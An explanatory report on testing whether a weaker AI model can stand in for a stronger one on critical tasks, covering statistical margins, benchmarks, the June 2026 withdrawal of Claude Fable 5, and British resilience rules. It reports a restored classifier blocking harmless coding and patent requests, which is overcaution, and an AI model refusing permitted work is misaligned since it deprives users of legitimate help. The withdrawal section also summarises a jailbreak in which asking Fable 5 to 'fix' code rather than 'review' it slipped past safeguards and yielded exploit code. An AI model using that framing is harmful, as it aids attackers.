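# Evaluating whether a weaker AI model can stand in for a stronger one on a critical task

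## What it means for a weaker model to be good enough

Companies, hospitals and public bodies use AI models that someone else owns and runs for parts of their daily work, and they can lose them at short notice. A government can order a model off the market, as the United States did with Anthropic's two strongest models in June 2026. The developer can retire it or withdraw it over a safety fault, a contract can lapse, or the servers can go down. Evaluating a substitute means finding out beforehand whether another model, usually a weaker one, would do the work well enough to keep the service going.

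A general practice might ask patients to type in their symptoms and medical history before they see the doctor. An AI model reads each summary and flags the patients who need more than routine care, such as a scan or a same-day referral. If the model stops answering with forty summaries in the queue, the practice can send them to a smaller model, apply a fixed rule (such as flagging everyone with chest pain) or have a nurse read them all. Each of these is a fallback, a way to keep the service running without its usual model.

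A contract with a second supplier may not be enough, because both suppliers can fail at once. According to a report in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), all four services were practically unreachable for some hours on 3 September 2026. Anthropic's problems lasted from 15:23 to 18:16 local time and OpenAI's from 16:43 to 18:55, so for an hour and a half neither company's models could have covered dependably for the other's.

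The model that does the task now is the incumbent, and the model that would take over is the substitute. A task is critical if its failure causes serious harm or stops a service that people depend on. Flagging urgent patients is a critical task for a medical practice, unlike drafting its newsletter. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given date. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and looks for top or near-top results on several benchmarks. California's frontier AI act, SB 53, instead covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Because the most capable models keep improving, a model can stop being a frontier model in the everyday sense while still exceeding this fixed legal threshold.

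### Three questions about a substitute

*MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), from the clinical software maker Cortico Health Technologies, tested twenty models on a task close to the practice's, using 900 summaries of synthetic patients. The doctor should send the patient on in 640 of these cases, and routine care is right in the other 260. Suppose the practice now uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and is considering GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, as a substitute.

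| | Urgent patients missed | Harmless patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.8% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| The practice's limit | 5% | 35% |

The substitute is worse than the incumbent. Out of a thousand urgent patients, it would miss 48, while the incumbent would miss 22. It also raises more false alarms.

A weaker model can count as good enough if it is worse than the stronger one by no more than a set amount, which statisticians call the non-inferiority margin. The practice has to set this margin before it sees any results. GPT-5.4 mini's miss rate for urgent patients is 2.6 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1's, so it passes with a margin of three points and fails with a margin of two.

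A weaker model can also be judged by whether it meets the minimum that the task needs. This test doesn't compare it with the incumbent, because the limits in the last row come from medicine. The American College of Surgeons has suggested that trauma services can accept missing 5% of serious cases and over-rating 25% to 35% of the others. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* reports this guideline, with the warning that no standard rate exists for all patients. General practice also differs from trauma care, and Cortico uses similar figures only to weigh one error against the other, not as a pass mark. A real practice would have to work out its own limits. If it settled on 5% and 35%, GPT-5.4 mini would pass, even though it failed the test of equality outright.

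Minimum acceptable service is the lowest level of quality, volume and speed at which a service still does its job for a stated time. A model that reads summaries accurately but finishes after the medical practice has closed falls short. The stated time matters because a practice might tolerate extra false alarms for two days but not for six months. British financial regulation has a related idea, the impact tolerance, which is the maximum disruption to an important service that a firm may allow.

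An incumbent can also fail to meet the minimum. If the practice had been using GPT-5.2, it would have missed even fewer urgent patients than with Fable 5.1, but flagged 40% of the harmless ones, above the limit of 35%. Perhaps nobody would have noticed, since people rarely test a model that is already in place. A substitute that flagged 42% would be only two points above the incumbent, and a practice that checked only the margin would accept it.

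Comparison with the incumbent is still useful because often nobody can state the minimum acceptable performance, and the incumbent's long record of tolerable service is then the best evidence available. Where people can state the minimum, they should do so before the test, when no favourite has emerged. Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (2026) gives software teams the same advice. It recommends that they first decide what the model must get right and how much failure they can tolerate, and only then compare the costs of the candidates that meet those requirements.

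### Two kinds of error, and the noise in both

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a model flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. GPT-5.4 mini has a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 69.2%. Neither figure means much alone. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on controlling the devices in a household and an office. The smallest, Qwen3.5 0.8B, answered all 116 requests with the same empty list, so it had a perfect record on requests for devices that the site did not own but never switched on a device that it should have.

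Plain accuracy can hide the same defect. If 20 of the practice's next 1,000 patients are urgent, a model that flags nobody is right 98% of the time and misses all 20. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 mini would miss one of them and flag about 300 of the other 980, so its accuracy would be about 70%. The practice should weigh the two kinds of error separately. Compared with Fable 5.1, GPT-5.4 mini would needlessly escalate about 38 more patients per thousand and miss one more urgent patient in every two thousand patients.

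All these rates are estimates from a limited number of cases. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, built so that if one repeated the test many times on fresh cases, a chosen share of the ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true rate. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, uses the Wilson formula. For k misses in n cases, with p̂ = k/n, the two ends of the range are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2/(4n)}{n}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

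where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Four misses among 100 urgent patients look like a comfortable 4%, but the interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%.

This means GPT-5.4 mini's pass is unproven. Cortico Health Technologies, using a different method, gives an interval of 3.5% to 6.2% for the model's miss rate, so the true rate could be above or below the 5% limit. The other two verdicts are firmer. Fable 5.1's interval for misses ends at 3.3%, below the start of GPT-5.4 mini's, and GPT-5.2's interval for false alarms starts at 36.4%, which is over the limit.

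Showing that a model with a true miss rate near 4% stays under 5% takes a large test. With 40 misses in 1,000 urgent cases, the upper end of the Wilson interval is still 5.4%. It falls just under 5% at about 2,000 cases with 80 misses. If 20 patients per thousand are urgent, the practice would have to see 100,000 people to collect that many cases. It would therefore need to gather urgent cases deliberately, from old records or other practices, long before it needed them.

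### Benchmarks and task-specific evaluations

MedSafe-Dx is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used as a proxy for some broader ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, which uses school word problems, scored by exact match, as a proxy for multi-step mathematical reasoning. The paper reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Such checks matter because a two-point gap between models on a few thousand questions is often small enough to be due to chance, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for these comparisons.

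The headline score is usually an average, and an average describes the questions that went into it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put this in a formula. Give each of n questions a difficulty z between 0 and 1, and let s(z) be a model's chance of success at that difficulty. The score is then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i)$$

so the number of questions at each difficulty sets how much that difficulty counts. Suppose an incumbent gets 98% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones right, and a substitute 97% and 50%. On a benchmark with nine easy questions for every hard one they score 96.2% and 92.3%, a gap of four points. In a clinic where half the cases are hard the gap is more than fifteen.

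A new mix of cases can also change how models rank. In *BenchScope* (2026), 10,000 random reweightings of six benchmarks put a different model first 38% of the time. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) had twelve models judge how urgently people needed care, using cases from five sources. When they left out the source made up of Reddit posts, GPT-5-mini fell from third place to eighth. On the full set it had slightly beaten the larger GPT-5.4, by 78.0% to 77.2%. Yet it rated 16.5% of cases as less urgent than they were, against 8.5% for GPT-5.4, and underrating urgency is the dangerous error for the practice.

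MedSafe-Dx excludes patients whose summaries didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer, but the practice can't exclude anyone. In an audit, the paper's reference reviewers judged 27.0% of model answers unsafe for the excluded patients, compared with 14.8% for those kept. One of the reviewers was Claude Fable 5.1, so its results in the table may look better than they should.

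A leaderboard is therefore a reasonable way to pick candidates, but the practice needs a task-specific evaluation before accepting one. This evaluation runs each candidate on the organisation's own work, as the service would run it. The inputs should be real summaries in their real proportions, plus additional urgent and awkward ones that the practice counts separately. Each input should be run several times, since a model can give different answers to the same input. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with thirteen researchers, who found single outputs misleading and cared a good deal about rare outliers.

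The test should also cover the prompt, meaning the instructions that go to the model with each case. An organisation that tests a weaker model with a bare prompt may reject one that would have been good enough with better instructions. Microsoft compared GPT-6 Astra with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 on moving a program to a newer version of Java. Without added guidance, Astra scored 93% and Sonnet 76%. With a packaged set of migration instructions, Astra stayed at 93% and Sonnet rose to 97%. Microsoft ran each set-up only five times, so Sonnet's four-point lead may be chance, but its 21-point gain is hard to attribute to chance.

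The form of the answer matters in the same way. When Linzmayer and colleagues let the models reply in ordinary conversation instead of choosing one of four labels, GPT-5.4 stayed at 77.2% and GPT-5-mini dropped to 67.7%. Scoring rules can mislead even more. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that one model scored 100% because the scoring program accepted only two of its 1,000 answers as valid, and both were correct.

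Offline tests most easily leave out the tools a model uses. Kasnesis and colleagues tested models offline with their home-automation system's own prompts and device lists, then had a person judge 46 requests on the running system. Offline, the best all-round local model trailed the hosted frontier model by about four points at operating devices. On the running system, the local set-up did worse on one of 26 cases. This is consistent with the offline result, though one case is weak evidence. The live run also exposed a fault that no test of single answers could have caught. A function in the framework always returned an empty record, so even correctly written programs always counted zero events.

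Whether a weaker model is good enough also depends on how heavily each kind of error counts. Cortico Health Technologies deducts seven points for a missed urgent patient and one for a needless escalation, and calls the ratio provisional. Another clinic might choose twenty to one, which could change its ranking of the candidate models even if their answers stayed the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally for weighting scores by how often a situation arises in use and by what is at stake in it.

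### Capability cliffs

A capability cliff is a sharp fall in success after a small change in the task. A weaker model may match the stronger one up to that point and fail almost everything beyond it, so the gap measured on one set of cases can be a poor guide to the gap on harder ones.

At the medical practice, the change could be a longer task, in which the model has to read the summary, look up the last blood test, compare the two and write the referral. It could be less guidance, if somebody cuts the list of warning signs from the prompt. It could also be a rare input, such as a disease the practice sees once in five years or a patient who writes in a mixture of two languages. Or the booking software might begin to accept only codes in a strict format, and a model that judges the patient correctly would still fail if it got the punctuation wrong.

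An evaluation can miss a sharp drop in performance, even if it is repeated many times, when the drop falls between the difficulty levels it tests. Sun and colleagues proved that if two performance curves differ only within one band of difficulty, and that band is no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring questions, then in the worst case no test detects the difference more often than it raises a false alarm. They were studying improvements in a model, but the mathematics is the same for a loss. Running the same forty summaries a hundred times would therefore not help the practice. It needs new cases in the gaps, such as records of two, four and eight pages, each tested with both the full and the short instructions.

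## June 2026: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are withdrawn

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched both off that Friday evening. They are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

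The withdrawal followed a report by Amazon researchers of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Forrester's *Total Recall*, citing the security researcher Katie Moussouris, reports that a request to review code for security issues triggered the safeguards but a request to fix the code did not, and that the process involved several manual steps.

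After the US government learned of the report, Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone late that evening. Even a customer who heard of the directive immediately would have had only a few hours to switch.

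Anthropic's weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group consisted of over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

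### What customers lost

Fable 5 had been out for only three days, which limited the damage. Forrester thought it unlikely that enterprises had suffered much, because most had not yet built the model into their products. The Next Web reported that developers and researchers who were testing it for production went back to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, which were significantly worse for heavy coding work.

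Security teams had more reason to object. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), the former White House cyber official Camille Stewart Gloster said that many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. Two days after the directive, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the administration to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

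Some of these defenders could still use Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the lost model that the directive didn't cover. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that Cisco and the security consultancy Dragos confirmed they still had it, but that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. R&D World (2026) collected the developers' own test results, in which the preview scored 77.8% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard problems from real software projects.

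No customer seems to have published a before-and-after test from those weeks. The only measured comparison came from Anthropic, which had a stake in the result. Anthropic tested weaker models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited one of them.

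A security team can learn very little from this about its own loss. Anthropic had described the vulnerabilities as relatively simple, and a test that every model passes can't show which models could handle harder ones. The company also writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. That is consistent with every model passing this test if the difference only appears on harder vulnerabilities.

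### What the launch-week tests predicted

Better evidence comes from the days before the withdrawal. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) compared the models on two benchmarks built from professional work. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) used a single job, rewriting the live collaboration system of Proof, a document editor that kept crashing. Two human senior engineers scored 89 and 96 on it.

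| Task | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting and debugging software (Mercor) | 65.5% | 45.3% | 40.8% |
| Law, banking and consulting (Mercor) | 45.0% | 42.5% | 38.4% |
| Problems from software projects (R&D World) | 80.0% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| Operating a desktop computer (R&D World) | 85.0% | 83.4% | 78.7% |
| Rewriting Proof's collaboration system (Every) | 91 | 63 | 62.5 |

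A software team that moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 could expect much worse results. The models were twenty points apart on Mercor's software benchmark, and chance can't explain a gap that large because Mercor gives margins of error of about six points. On the professional tasks, the gap was 2.5 points and the margins were about four, so a bank or law firm might not have noticed the change.

Even there, some losses don't show up in the average. Of the 480 professional tasks, Fable 5 solved eight that no other model had solved, all in law. A firm whose critical task resembled one of those would have had no replacement model.

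The best substitute could also come from another company. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.0% on the investment banking tasks, compared with 47.7% for Fable 5 and 46.3% for Opus 4.8. But across all the professional tasks, Gemini took an average of 59 steps, compared with 23 for Fable 5, and processed more than three times as much text. A bank with a deadline would have had to check that Gemini met the bank's minimums for speed and volume as well as quality.

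Opus 4.8 was also not always the best Opus model. Ben's Bites' *Bye bye Fable* reports the ranking on a benchmark that the finance software company Ramp made from its own engineering problems. Fable 5 came first, followed by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 at about the same level, and then Opus 4.8. At Every, Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, barely half of Opus 4.8's score. Of the two, Opus 4.8 would have been the better fallback for Every, but apparently not for Ramp.

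### What a customer would have needed to test beforehand

Customers had less than four days to run Fable 5 alongside another model. After that, they could compare a substitute only with the Fable 5 answers they had saved. To apply a non-inferiority margin, a customer therefore needed saved real requests, along with Fable 5's answers, their scores and the time each took. Customers could still have tested a substitute against the minimum acceptable service without Fable 5.

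In June many customers could do without Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the substitute was probably the model they had used the week before. They still had their old prompts and knew its weaknesses. That knowledge goes out of date as people adapt to a stronger model. In *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic marketing page, the engineer Nate Schmidt says that at Cursor, a coding tool company, he no longer had to repeat his goals to Fable 5 or remind it of the context, and that his team took up rewrites it had shelved as too costly.

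A weaker model can hit a capability cliff when prompts get shorter or tasks get harder. Schmidt gave a Claude Opus model a one-line instruction to build a rocket in a space-flight simulator and land it on the moon. The model ran for twelve hours or more without success. Given the same instruction, Fable 5 first flew an orbital mission to collect data, then landed within a couple of hours. These are single runs, but they suggest a useful test. A customer could add the orbital mission to the weaker model's instructions and rerun the task to see whether the model lacked the skill or only the plan.

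Schmidt's rule is that people who already know the route to a solution may not need Fable 5. If so, one precaution is to have the strong model write down the route while that model is still available. Ben's Bites quotes the developer known as shadcn, who recommends using the best model to make durable plans and specifications that a cheaper one can carry out later. Every's results are weak evidence that this works across models. GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 when carrying out a plan written by Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.7 working alone scored 33.5. But Every gives no score for GPT-5.5 without the plan, so it is unclear how much the plan helped.

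A customer also had reason to test again in July, because Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic trained it to block Amazon's technique, which it does in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. A lawyer writing for the firm Steptoe had earlier seen Fable 5 balk at bland patent questions about pharmaceutical products, and found the restored model "even touchier than before".

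So some customers of Fable 5 now get part of their work from Opus 4.8 on an ordinary day. If the classifier diverted a tenth of the tasks in Mercor's software benchmark at random, the expected score would fall from 65.5% to

$$0.9 \times 65.5\% + 0.1 \times 45.3\% \approx 63.5\%$$

The real diversions fall mostly on requests that look like security work, rather than at random, so a team that does almost only security work could get Opus 4.8 for much of its day.

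### The cause of the loss

Opus 4.8 was available in June only because the directive named two models and left the rest of Anthropic's alone. Other causes remove more.

| Cause | What the user loses | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Order against named models | Those models | The provider's other models |
| Retirement | One model, usually on a known date | The provider's newer models |
| Dispute with the provider | All its models | Another provider, or a model that the user runs itself |
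| Outage at the provider | Often all its models, for hours | The same, if already connected |
| Terms that exclude a region | All its models, for staff there | A provider that permits use in the region |

Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the US military had already lost access to every Anthropic model in March because of a dispute, when the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs cut off their Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models, reportedly because of Anthropic's terms of use. Those staff could not use Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Fable 5 because they had access to neither.

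A model from the same provider is the easiest substitute to arrange, since the contract and the connection are already in place, but it covers only the first two rows of the table. To cover the other rows, an organisation needs a second substitute from elsewhere, with its own prompts and its own test. Forrester advises against simply moving to a European or Chinese provider, because that exchanges one government's control for another's. It suggests using those providers' models as backups, along with models the organisation runs on its own machines. It also recommends asking software suppliers which models their products contain, since a company can depend on Fable 5 through a tool it bought.

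A withdrawal on safety grounds can also threaten the substitute. Anthropic objected that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new deployments. If the government had accepted the comparison and kept the standard, it would have had grounds to withdraw the substitutes too. The more closely a substitute matches the model it replaces in the ability that worries the authorities, the more likely it is to be withdrawn at the same time.

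### Why substitutes make a dangerous model easier to withdraw

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, gave an early account of how developers could pull back a model that proves dangerous after release. Their measures range from restricting particular users or uses to shutting the model down. They recommended that developers keep control over access, prepare teams and response plans, and agree with downstream users beforehand that they may take such measures. Even with that agreement, customers with a critical task still need something to run it on.

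The effect of a tested substitute on the decision is easy to put in symbols. Suppose officials believe that, with probability p, leaving a model in service will cause damage D that a withdrawal would prevent, and that withdrawing it will cost its users C. Withdrawal is worthwhile when

$$pD > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{D}$$

If tested substitutes cut C to a fifth, officials can justify acting at a fifth of the probability they would otherwise need. Early evidence of danger tends to be weak, so this lower threshold could determine whether they act in time. Substitutes also reduce the pressure to reverse a sound decision, such as the pressure from the executives' letter that arrived within two days.

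The drawback of using substitutes to make withdrawals less disruptive is that unjustified orders become less disruptive too. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, told his followers that he couldn't tell whether the June directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in statute, which substitutes don't provide.

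A more direct objection in the executives' letter is that if a weaker model does safety work worse, its users miss flaws that the stronger model would have found, and attackers may find them first. That damage belongs in C, and a substitute that looks adequate on ordinary work can still allow most of it. Gloster added that a blunt restriction can push people into less transparent workarounds, which could mean untested substitutes.

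Anthropic's comparison of the models bears on both sides of this inequality. If weaker models find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 takes little away from defenders or attackers, so it prevents little damage. If only the strongest model can find them, the withdrawal prevents more damage but also hurts defenders more. In security, the useful skill and the dangerous one are largely the same, so a good substitute cannot settle whether the withdrawal is justified, as it might for a model whose danger is unrelated to its users' work.

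Selective access is one way to avoid this problem. Two weeks after the directive, the government let the chosen US organisations use Mythos 5 again, while the public still had no access to Fable 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad, who meanwhile had to defend their systems with whatever else they had.

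## British financial rules: setting the minimum acceptable service

When Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, its customers had a few hours to decide how much worse a model they could accept. British banks and insurers have to settle such questions in advance. Since March 2022, two regulators have required them to identify their most important services and state how much disruption to each is too much. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets, and sets out its rules in *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*.

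The rules cover any technology that a firm depends on. Shelby (2026) reports in *The AI Resilience Gap* that the FCA has said explicitly that this includes AI, and that it doesn't intend to write separate AI rules. The FCA also didn't mean the rules to replace business continuity planning, the older practice of preparing to keep working through a disruption. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the international standard for that practice, ISO 22301, which any organisation can follow.

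Under the British rules, a firm setting the limit assumes that the disruption has already happened and ignores its cause and probability. This approach suits planning for the loss of an AI model well, because a customer could have worked out in May how a week without the model would affect its own clients, even though hardly anyone could have put a probability on the June directive.

### From a list of services to a limit

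This example uses an invented bank and made-up figures to show how the method works. Every night, the bank's systems hold about 2,000 outgoing payments that look suspicious, of which about 100 are real frauds. An AI model, the incumbent, reads each alert together with the account's history. It then either releases the payment or escalates it to the fraud team, which starts work at 6 a.m.

The bank starts by listing its important services. Under the PRA's rules, each delivers a specific outcome to an identifiable user outside the firm, and the list should be fairly short. Payments belong on the list, but sorting fraud alerts doesn't, because no customer asks for it. Payments still depend on that sorting, since a held payment can't go out until someone has dealt with its alert. The PRA gives the similar example of a trade that the risk department has to clear before anyone can execute it. The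 FCA tells firms to consider how many clients use a service, how vulnerable they are and whether they could get it elsewhere.

Next, the bank works out how the harm would grow if the sorting stopped. ISO 22301 calls this a business impact analysis. The organisation picks the kinds of harm that matter to it, then estimates each one over time. Suppose the fraud team can read 400 alerts a day. If the bank kept holding everything, 1,600 payments would still be stuck after one day and 3,200 after two, nearly all of them legitimate wages, rents and house deposits. If it released everything unread, the legitimate payments would arrive, but so would 100 frauds a night, worth £200,000 at an average of £2,000 each.

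Different harms can become intolerable at different times. The PRA describes a firm that looks after securities for asset managers. After six hours of disruption, its clients can't settle their trades, and after eight hours, the damage to its reputation threatens the firm. The firm can meet both limits by planning for the six-hour one.

The bank can now set its own impact tolerance, which the PRA defines as the "maximum tolerable level of disruption" to a service on the list. A firm must express this limit as a length of time and can add other measures, such as how long the service may run below a given percentage of normal capacity. The PRA's *Operational Resilience Requirements* place the limit at the first point where disruption would threaten the firm's soundness or, for the most important firms, the stability of the financial system.

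ISO 22301 uses two time frames. The longer is the maximum tolerable period of disruption, after which the harm becomes unacceptable. Within the shorter one, work must resume at a "specified minimum acceptable capacity". Planners also use the term minimum business continuity objective. ISO's 2021 definition, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary, is the "minimum capacity or level of services or products that is acceptable" to an organisation for achieving its objectives during a disruption. ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a standard on preparing computer systems for disruptions, still uses the term.

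A minimum business continuity objective, which sets the lowest acceptable level of service, is more useful for judging a substitute model than an impact tolerance, which limits disruption, because it describes what the model has to do. But the steps of the impact analysis in ISO 22301 fix only when the reduced service must start, so the bank also has to set how long that service can last.

The bank then maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information the service depends on, including anything suppliers provide. The PRA holds a firm responsible even when a supplier causes the failure. Mapping can change the limits. For example, if the same AI model also writes the case summaries the fraud team reads, losing it slows the team too, and 400 alerts a day may no longer be realistic.

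Finally, the bank tests whether it could stay within its limits in severe but plausible scenarios. The FCA's list of scenarios includes the loss of critical third-party services. The PRA suggests drawing on past incidents, and making a scenario harder by removing more resources or keeping them unavailable for longer. It also wants firms to test some scenarios in which they expect to exceed their limits, so their boards know what the plan can't handle. A bank that relies on an AI model can draw on two recent incidents. Fable 5 was unavailable for about eighteen days in June, and several providers failed on the same afternoon in September.

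### The bank's minimum in numbers

| What the bank measures | Limit | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Real frauds escalated | At least 95% | Losses of up to £50,000 per incident |
| Alerts sent to staff | At most 400 a night | Eight investigators reading 50 each |
| Finishing time | 6 a.m. | Start of the fraud team's shift |
| Duration | Up to five days | The same £50,000 |

Together these limits are the minimum acceptable service, and a substitute can be checked against each of them. The bank faces the same sample-size question as the medical practice, which is how many known frauds it needs to prove the 95%.

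The first and last limits depend on each other. If staff recognise every fraud that reaches them, the loss from an incident is

$$\text{loss} = 100 \times (1 - s) \times £2{,}000 \times d$$

where s is the share of frauds that the substitute escalates and d is the number of nights. With s at 95% and d at five, the loss is £50,000. If the bank wanted to cover ten nights for the same money, the substitute would have to escalate 97.5%, and for the eighteen days that Fable 5 was away it would need 98.6%. A model can therefore be good enough for an outage but not for a government order. The bank could accept it for five days if it also had a plan for the sixth.

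The limit on alerts determines the specificity that the substitute needs. If it escalates 95 frauds, it can escalate at most 305 of the 1,900 harmless payments before reaching the limit, so it has to leave about 84% of them alone.

The finishing time determines how fast the model must work. Between midnight and 6 a.m., a model that works through the alerts one by one has 10.8 seconds for each. If the incumbent fails at midnight and the bank switches only at 3 a.m., the substitute has 5.4 seconds for each. A model that takes 20 seconds per alert would then have to work on four at once, and its provider would have to allow four simultaneous requests from a customer that normally sends it almost none.

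The FCA also tells firms to set tolerances that suit peak demand. Suppose the bank gets 3,000 alerts on the last Friday before Christmas, with 150 frauds among them, and the team can still read only 400. The substitute now must escalate 143 frauds, which leaves room for only 257 of the 2,850 harmless payments, so the specificity it needs rises from 84% to 91%. A bank that tested the substitute on ordinary nights might not discover the higher requirement until December.

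### Shelby's framework for AI

Shelby, of Oxford's computer science department, argues that financial firms do too little of this for AI. He cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which about three quarters of firms already used AI. Firms tend to have specialists in model risk check whether a model is fair, accurate and well documented, so a model can pass every check even if the firm has nothing to replace it with. Other people keep the list of important services, and the two groups rarely share a register.

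His AI Resilience Framework, published in July 2026, has five steps:

1. Map every AI component to the important services that rely on it, including components inside purchased software.
2. Sort the components by how critical they are and how easily the firm could do without them.
3. Extend impact tolerances from downtime to correctness.
4. Give every component above the lowest tier a fallback with the people and resources to run it.
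5. Add up the dependence on each provider across all services.

For the second step, he uses a "criticality-substitutability matrix". A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if people or fixed rules could take over within the impact tolerance, and irreducible if nothing could.

| | Substitutable | Degradable | Irreducible |
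|---|---|---|---|
| High criticality | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Low criticality | Tier 4 | (not listed) | Tier 3 |

Shelby calls Tier 1 the danger zone. The board should know about these components, and the firm should plan for losing the provider and try to engineer a way out of the tier. For Tier 2, the firm sets a tolerance for running without the component and regularly practises doing so. Tier 3 components need watching because people may start to use them for more important work. Standard monitoring is enough for Tier 4. Shelby's summary of the tiers leaves out low-criticality components that people or rules could replace, but Tier 4 seems to fit them.

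One of Shelby's examples is close to the invented bank. A firm replaces its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model and switches the rules off. This puts the model in Tier 1, which the firm could have avoided by keeping the old rules in working order. In another example, an AI assistant answers customers' first questions and a staffed call centre backs it up, which puts the assistant in Tier 2. His principle is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control", and the danger here is that the firm sees few calls coming in and cuts the call centre's staff.

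In the matrix, Shelby defines "substitutable" by effort and time but not quality, which matters when comparing models. The bank could connect a second model in an afternoon and move its fraud alerts to Tier 2, even if that model missed three times as many frauds as the bank can accept. Only a test of the substitute can show which tier is right, so a cautious bank would treat the component as irreducible until a fallback had passed.

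Shelby applies the proposed framework to three stylised cases, but he has no data on whether firms that follow it cope better when they lose a model. He describes the two scales as qualitative and suggests that a numerical score for substitutability could follow.

### Wrong answers that arrive on time

The extension to correctness is the most useful part of the framework for judging a weaker model. Shelby worries about silent degradation, in which a model keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse. In his example, a lender uses a model to score credit applications, then moves into a new group of customers whom the model judges badly. Every score still arrives within the time allowed, so a tolerance measured only in hours of downtime is not breached.

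Shelby is mostly thinking of drift, but switching to a weaker model can do the same damage in one night. Suppose the bank's substitute escalates only 85 of the 100 frauds, sends staff 300 alerts in total and finishes at 3 a.m. That is well within the limits on workload and time. The fraud team has an easier morning than usual and may well conclude that the switch was a success. But the bank now loses £30,000 a night instead of £10,000 and passes its £50,000 limit on the second night. The FCA expects firms to report any failure to meet an impact tolerance, but the bank may not discover this one until customers notice the missing money.

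Spot checks are a weak defence. In this example the substitute releases 1,700 payments, 15 of them fraudulent. If staff reread 100 of these at random, they have about a 40% chance of finding no fraud. A better check, which Shelby also recommends, is to feed the model cases whose answers the firm already knows. If the bank slipped 40 old frauds into the queue, a model that escalates 85% of frauds would miss about six, and one that escalates 95% would miss about two. A few nights of this would probably expose the problem, at least for types of fraud the bank has seen before.

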